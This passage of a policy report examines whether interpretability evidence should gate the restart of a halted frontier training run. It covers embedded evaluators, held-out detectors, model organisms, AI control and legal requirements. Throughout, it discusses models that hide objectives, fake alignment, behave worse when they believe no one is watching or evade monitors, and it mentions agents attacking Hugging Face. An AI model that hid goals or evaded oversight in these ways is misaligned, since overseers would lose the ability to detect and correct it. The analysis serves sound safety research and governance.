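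A suppression experiment that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because the model's behaviour may not depend on whether it suspects a test, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong direction. Test prompts also tend to be more dramatic than ordinary requests, so a direction built from them could represent drama as well as testing. A judge could treat worse behaviour under suppression as a reason to keep training halted, but would need evidence that the suppression worked before counting unchanged behaviour in the developer's favour.

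### What outside evaluators have been able to see

The developer usually chooses the tests, runs them and decides what to publish. In September 2026, Amodei proposed that every frontier company host embedded evaluators, outsiders with continuing access much like an employee's. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's evaluators would have desks, badges, laptops and mostly the same tools as its internal risk teams. They would check whether the company followed its stated practices and help assess both its finished models and how it trained them. Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI.

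Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that from October, six METR staff had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to systems roughly equivalent to that of the company's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto what they publish about risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can criticise publicly without revealing what was removed. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Withholding the architecture could make independent interpretability work harder, because researchers need to know where in a model their measurements come from.

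According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the skills Anthropic expects of an evaluator include noticing when an evaluation has failed, for example because the model is pretending to be aligned.

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work before, on weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

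METR has also disagreed with the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer and an outside judge with extensive access to the same information can therefore disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold.

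The public can check less than METR can. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic's redactions covered some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what was speeding up Anthropic's research would help others go faster too.

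### The complaints about OpenAI

OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire are narrower. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study the incentives in training and assess whether monitors would detect a model's reasoning about working against its developers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo can speak to and can withhold information to protect its intellectual property. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

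None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx of Nightingale. thezvi adds that none has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

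The terms bar OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and they let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But if an OpenAI employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety for breaking its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, later called Altman's promise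 of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

Even generous access is of limited use without enough time. In the Hugging Face investigation, the three researchers had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. Mother Jones quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, as saying that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

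### What the remedies cost

A judge could hold one test out, keeping it secret and telling the developer only whether the model passed. This slows the leak of information about the test but does not stop it. Each result can reveal up to one bit, so ten attempts could in principle be enough to distinguish among 1,024 versions of a model. The judge would therefore have to limit the attempts or keep replacing the test. A developer whose model fails also learns that something is wrong without learning what to fix. And if the judge reserves the best detector for the final test, researchers can't use it to improve the model in the meantime. For example, OpenAI's researchers will use the findings from Goodfire's work there to debug training runs, so the same tools could not serve as a held-out test of those runs.

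An outside team could create secret model organisms by planting flaws in copies of the halted model, then see whether the inspectors find them, as in the blind auditing games. This would show whether the inspection method had stopped working on that model. The team would need permission to train the copies, enough computing power to make dozens of them, and several weeks, during which the training run might stay paused. Publishing the flaws afterwards would make them unusable for the next decision, but keeping them secret would prevent the public from judging whether they were realistic.

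A rule against training on the detector is easy to write, but enforcing it means checking every source of reward and every filter on the training data. Developers can break such a rule by accident. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic exposed chains of thought to graders in 8% of the reinforcement-learning episodes for three of its models. A developer could make the equivalent mistake with activations by using a probe's flags to choose which transcripts to train on. The reviewer also warns that training on a model's visible answers can change its reasoning, and that new models can inherit habits from the outputs of older ones. A detector might therefore weaken even if everyone obeyed the rule. The rule would also forbid training against a detector when doing so would make the model more honest.

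The rule would be easier to enforce if an independent body held the detector, its threshold and the test prompts, and ran the inspection itself, because a developer can't train directly on a detector it doesn't have. But many of these tools have to be fitted to each model, so that body would need staff, computing power and activations from the new model well before the decision. If it also needed the weights, someone could steal them from there too. Goyal and colleagues found that one layer of activations gave auditors most of the benefit in detecting lies, which suggests that the body might manage with less access.

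Someone also has to pay the custodian. Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. A levy on all developers would weaken the financial tie between evaluator and developer, but would probably need legislation. Custody also would not fully protect a secret probe, which might stop working if the developer trained its model against a similar probe built from published research.

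## Whether interpretability should be required and the requirements proposed so far

Keeping a detector secret and out of training is worth the cost only if a test of the model's internals belongs in the resumption condition at all. The argument that it does has three steps:

1. Behaviour alone cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective.
2. The only other kind of evidence comes from inside the model.
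3. A condition that requires the absence of hidden objectives must therefore require internal evidence.

### How far the argument holds

Seth and Sankarapu defend the claim about behaviour by pointing out that a model that hides an objective in every test leaves the same record as a model that never had one. Suppose a flawed model reveals its flaw in 1% of tests, independently. It would pass 500 tests undetected only 0.7% of the time, so a clean record would reduce a 10% probability that the model is flawed to less than 0.1%. But if a flawed model would recognise every test and always hide the flaw, its record would be clean regardless, and the probability would stay at 10%. The claim therefore holds for models that can reliably tell a test from real use, but is weaker for other models. Seth and Sankarapu think behavioural tests are often adequate for limits on a specific capability or for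 measured bias.

Developers also have evidence from outside the model, because they know how they trained it. In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of three safety cases, one of which examines each stage of training to rule out particular ways a model could become malign. For example, pretraining might teach a model many personas, and later training might strengthen a malicious one. But Anthropic knew of no promising way to show in general that a model is not malign, so evidence from training can reduce the doubt but not remove it.

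The conclusion also holds only if the condition has to be about hidden objectives. A developer could instead contain and monitor the model, so that even a misaligned one would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has sketched this approach, known as AI control, on the assumption that the model might be malign. Anthropic acknowledges that the safety argument no longer applies if someone steals the model, because the thief would not use the same monitoring. Containment could justify resuming a training run, but the developer would need a new argument for whatever it did with the finished model.

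A narrower argument for requiring interpretability still holds. If a condition requires the absence of hidden objectives, and the model can recognise tests, its behaviour is not enough to show that the condition is met. Internal evidence is the most obvious way to fill the gap, though present methods may fail to do so. Evan Hubinger, commenting on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, thought interpretability would probably be necessary for good safety evaluations. He agreed that detecting deception with interpretability is very hard, but considered the alternatives even harder.

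### Objections and replies

If interpretability were required, training might never resume. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that reverse-engineering AI models starts from a flawed assumption. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation a person could keep in mind might take up a kilobyte, about a billion times less. If such a short explanation captured what the model does, developers could probably have built a much smaller model. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases in which risks often arise. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a DeepMind study that spent months on how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, performs one task. The components the researchers identified explained less when the format of the task changed slightly.

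However, an inspector deciding whether training can restart can ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether the model is trying to please its reward model, without needing a summary of the whole model. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, which they say has helped researchers make models more honest. Many probes also work on such patterns. Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection is therefore a good reason not to require a complete list of features or circuits, but a weaker reason not to require a probe.

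Some people would welcome a permanent halt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a misaligned superintelligence would overpower human oversight. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) summarises part of this argument as a claim that such a system would understand people better than people understood it. If the argument is right, a condition nobody can meet would be justified. But the argument is about superintelligence, and it doesn't settle whether the models that companies halted in 2026 were close to superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues thought the attack on Hugging Face looked more like a failure of security engineering than a new conceptual problem.

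The opposite risk is that a developer could meet a weak requirement without learning much. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers high-risk systems and does not yet apply. Under it, human overseers should be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. Seth and Sankarapu note that it sets no standard of accuracy, so a developer could comply with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most. Hendrycks and Hiscott cite a 2020 study in which these maps barely changed when researchers set some of the model's layers to random values, which means the maps revealed little about what the model had learned. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety engineering called "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a system without making it safer.

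Understanding a model also does not necessarily make it safe. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who wrote *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* in August 2023, points out that part of a system's reasoning can take place outside its network. If a model looks up a recipe book and follows it, an inspector would have to read the book to know what the model will do. This has become more relevant since 2023, because agents such as those that attacked Hugging Face can pass messages and files to one another. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a method for finding the circuit that makes a model refuse dangerous requests could also help an attacker disable that circuit.

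Segerie's broadest objection is that other methods can probably do better at whatever people want to use interpretability for. He expected that if DeepMind ever found deception in a language model, ordinary prompting would have played a large part. Much of the evidence from 2026 supports him. The best tools in AuditBench relied on prompting, and the auditor who identified Anthropic's saboteurs did so by reading transcripts. But natural language autoencoders helped auditors find a planted motive that they usually missed without these tools. Researchers also need access to activations to suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested.

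Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied to Segerie that people can rarely imagine the uses of a scientific breakthrough beforehand, and gave electricity as an example. *Against Blanket Arguments Against Interpretability* grants that Segerie has three valid general reasons for doubt, but says that a blanket critique has to show that interpretability would hardly ever make AI noticeably safer. Both replies give good reasons to fund the research, but advocates of a requirement must also show that the methods work on the model in question by the time someone must decide. Segerie later wrote that some of his claims had become incorrect and that he now thought interpretability more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Korznikov and colleagues reported poor results for SAEs in 2026, which weakens that reason.

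### What existing laws ask for

No law in force appears to require a developer to submit evidence from a model's activations. The best available survey is Seth and Sankarapu's inventory of 21 instruments, which includes laws, voluntary codes, a vetoed bill and the companies' own safety frameworks. For each instrument, they compared the access on which the accepted evidence depends with the access independent verifiers can normally get. They call a shortfall in the verifiers' access an audit gap. They ranked access in five levels: testing a model's behaviour, reading documents about it, seeing some of its internals, seeing all its weights and training data, and inspection by the state.

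California's SB-53, for instance, requires developers of frontier models to describe how they assess catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents within 15 days. Developers can comply using their own tests and documents. According to the inventory, Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models, and South Korea's AI Basic Act also rely on behavioural tests and documents. China's rules for generative AI add state inspection. Seth and Sankarapu classify only SB-1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, as assuming full white-box access.

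They rate three instruments red, meaning that verifiers lack the access the instrument depends on and could not easily get it. One is SB-53, which accepts evidence that requires only behavioural tests and documents. They rate it red because such evidence could not verify claims about catastrophic risk. This is a fair criticism of the law, but it concerns the strength of the evidence, while the red rating is defined by lack of access.

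Seth and Sankarapu's survey stops in early 2026, and they checked only four of its 21 entries against the primary texts. They also had to judge what access a verifier should be able to get. A lawyer who read all the statutes, including newer ones, might find an exception.

### Anthropic's sketch of a safety case

The closest thing to a full interpretability requirement is another of the sketches that Anthropic published in 2024. In it, a hypothetical developer wants to deploy a model capable of sabotaging the developer's work. The developer's two main claims are that the model cannot carry out sabotage or undermine oversight without activating features the developer monitors, and that it cannot behave differently in tests and in real use without getting caught.

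To support these claims, the developer trains a feature dictionary on every layer and uses a weaker, more trusted model to label the entries. The developer then picks out high-concern features, such as an intention to carry out a harmful plan. If one of these becomes active in use, the session ends. If that happens more than a handful of times, the developer withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one. The developer never uses the features in training, so training doesn't reward the model for hiding them.

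For the claim about tests, the developer tells the model that it is being used without monitoring and strengthens features related to truth, so that the model behaves as if it believed this. The developer then does the same with a statement that the model is being tested. The model should perform about equally well in both situations and never misbehave when it thinks nobody is watching. Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes behaved worse without its suspicion that it was being tested, which would have counted against the developer in a safety case like this one.

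The sketch uses model organisms to check the method. In three of them, features of concern must be active whenever the model misbehaves, and turning those features off must prevent the misbehaviour. Three models are too few to show high sensitivity. A red team also tries to build a flawed model that gets past the whole procedure and must explain how the flaw could plausibly arise in training.

Another check deals with features missing from the dictionary. Suppose it takes at least 250 training examples to plant a backdoor, and an SAE needs about 50 examples of a pattern to learn a feature for it. An SAE trained on a fifth of the data would get about 50 of the 250 examples, just enough to learn the feature. The developer assumes that an accidental flaw needs more examples than a deliberate backdoor, so the SAE should learn a feature for it too. Anthropic admitted that the experiment might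 not work, or might require an impractically large dictionary.

Anthropic listed other gaps. A feature for harmful intentions would probably also be active when the model writes about Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. The model's representations might change over a long conversation, and natural misalignment might work differently from planted misalignment. Anthropic also did not know how to score the game between the red and blue teams. If the red team wins once, and the blue team then improves its method and wins every later round, it isn't clear whether the developer has passed.

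All the evidence in the sketch is imaginary and based on Anthropic's optimistic view of how the experiments would turn out. Anthropic said that none of its three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage and that nothing in them was a commitment.

### A pilot for outside verifiers

Seth and Sankarapu propose a smaller, voluntary scheme in which outside evaluators check internal evidence for one specific claim. It has six parts:

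| Item | What it requires |
|---|---|
| P1 | A claim that a test can settle, such as "the model reliably refuses detailed help with making bioweapons" |
| P2 | A probe, an activation-patching result, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training |
| P3 | Minimum results that the verifier or another independent body sets beforehand |
| P4 | A repeat of the work by the verifier in a secure enclave, which is hardware that runs the model without exposing its weights |
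| P5 | A fixed computing budget, such as one day on a single H100 chip |
| P6 | A public report, whatever the outcome |

The probe needs an AUROC of at least 0.95. Removing the components the developer identifies must lower the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations. If the rate has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, for example, it must fall by at least 6 points. The comparison must also show that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training.

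These minimums are clearer than anything OpenAI or Anthropic published about resuming training in 2026, but the minimum for the probe is fairly low. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* exceeded it and still missed most cases at a 1% false-positive rate.

The bigger problem is P1. Seth and Sankarapu want internal evidence because no set of test prompts can prove that a model has no hidden objective. But for the same reason, P1 does not allow the claim "the model has no hidden objective". A developer could use the pilot for a narrower claim, such as "the model reports failed tests as failures", which would be useful but would leave open whether the model has a hidden objective.

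Seth and Sankarapu accept that a developer might learn to produce convincing internal evidence that means little. They require three kinds of evidence because a misleading result in one is less likely to appear in all three. This helps only if the three kinds can fail independently. A probe and a patching experiment that use the same prompts could both miss a behaviour that those prompts never trigger.

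Nobody has run the pilot. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible today in secure enclaves for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. For frontier models with more than 405 billion, they say that running the model in an enclave would be prohibitively expensive and that developers may not want to share the version from before safety training. If nobody could reliably reproduce the evidence, they would have governments ask developers to support narrower claims rather than accept weak proof of broad ones.

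### Testing the person who decides

Barrett and colleagues worry instead that an executive might approve a safety case without understanding it, particularly if there is little time and an AI system wrote much of the text. They propose two documents. One, an Understanding Basis, sets out the safety argument, the evidence for it and why that evidence is good enough for the decision. It also lists the argument's simplifications and explains why each is close enough to the truth. One simplification might be that a model with a planted flaw resembles a model with a natural one.

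In a Personal Understanding Statement, the decision-maker claims to understand all this well enough to take responsibility for it. To support the claim, they should be able to explain the argument, follow its reasoning, predict how it would change in new circumstances, challenge it and revise it. Barrett and colleagues suggest tests such as defending the argument without help from AI, or finding the error in a plausible automated analysis. The decision-maker may rely on experts but must say where they do so and why those experts deserve trust.

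The statement includes a register of what the decision-maker does not understand. Each entry records how well they understand the item and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, the decision-maker must close the gap, justify relying on someone else or hold off. Other gaps can stay. The overall verdict on the decision-maker's understanding can be sufficient, sufficient with reservations or insufficient.

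A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, that wanted to use Google's Gemini 2.5 to write software for robots that work alongside people. The team started with DeepMind's published argument that its models were not capable enough to cause severe harm by scheming, but found that the argument relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer would not have. The team could not make a sound case for deployment, so it asked instead whether RobotCorp should invest in better controls and more evidence.

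The result is encouraging because the method stopped the team from approving something it could not justify. But the company was fictional, and nobody took the team's tests of understanding. The method also does not require interpretability, since a decision-maker could pass the tests by correctly understanding that nobody knows whether the model has a hidden objective and that the decision does not depend on knowing.

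### One halted laboratory under each proposal

Suppose a laboratory wants to restart a reinforcement-learning run that it halted on a frontier model. Outside auditors have found no hidden objective, and a deception probe has an AUROC of 0.97. A sparse autoencoder has produced a list of features for some layers, but many features are known to be missing.

Current laws, as Seth and Sankarapu describe them, would not make the restart depend on any of these three results. In California, the laboratory would have to publish its assessment of catastrophic risk and report critical incidents, but mentioning the probe would be optional.

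Anthropic's sketch is about deployment, but by the same reasoning the laboratory should wait until it has extended the dictionary to every layer, tested the features on model organisms and run the experiment on the model's belief that nobody is watching. The clean audit would be stronger evidence if the same auditors had caught the red team's flawed models. The probe might make up for part of the missing list, since Anthropic says a similar safety case could use probes instead of features.

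Seth and Sankarapu's pilot would have the laboratory replace "no hidden objective" with a claim that a test can settle. If the probe addressed that claim, and a verifier could reproduce its score of 0.97, the probe would meet the minimum. The laboratory would still need the patching result and the comparison with the earlier model, and it might not be able to provide either in an enclave at this scale. The pilot would not use the feature list. The verifier would publish the outcome, but the pilot has no rule for deciding from that outcome whether the laboratory may train.

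Under Barrett and colleagues' method, the laboratory's chief executive would have to enter the missing features in the register. If the case for restarting is that the model has no hidden objective, the decision depends on those features, and the executive would have to get more evidence, justify relying on the auditors or keep the run halted. The executive could also change the decision, as the RobotCorp team did, and approve a shorter run without internet access to gather the missing evidence. The safety argument for that run would rest mainly on containment, and the executive would have to show that they understand how the containment could fail.
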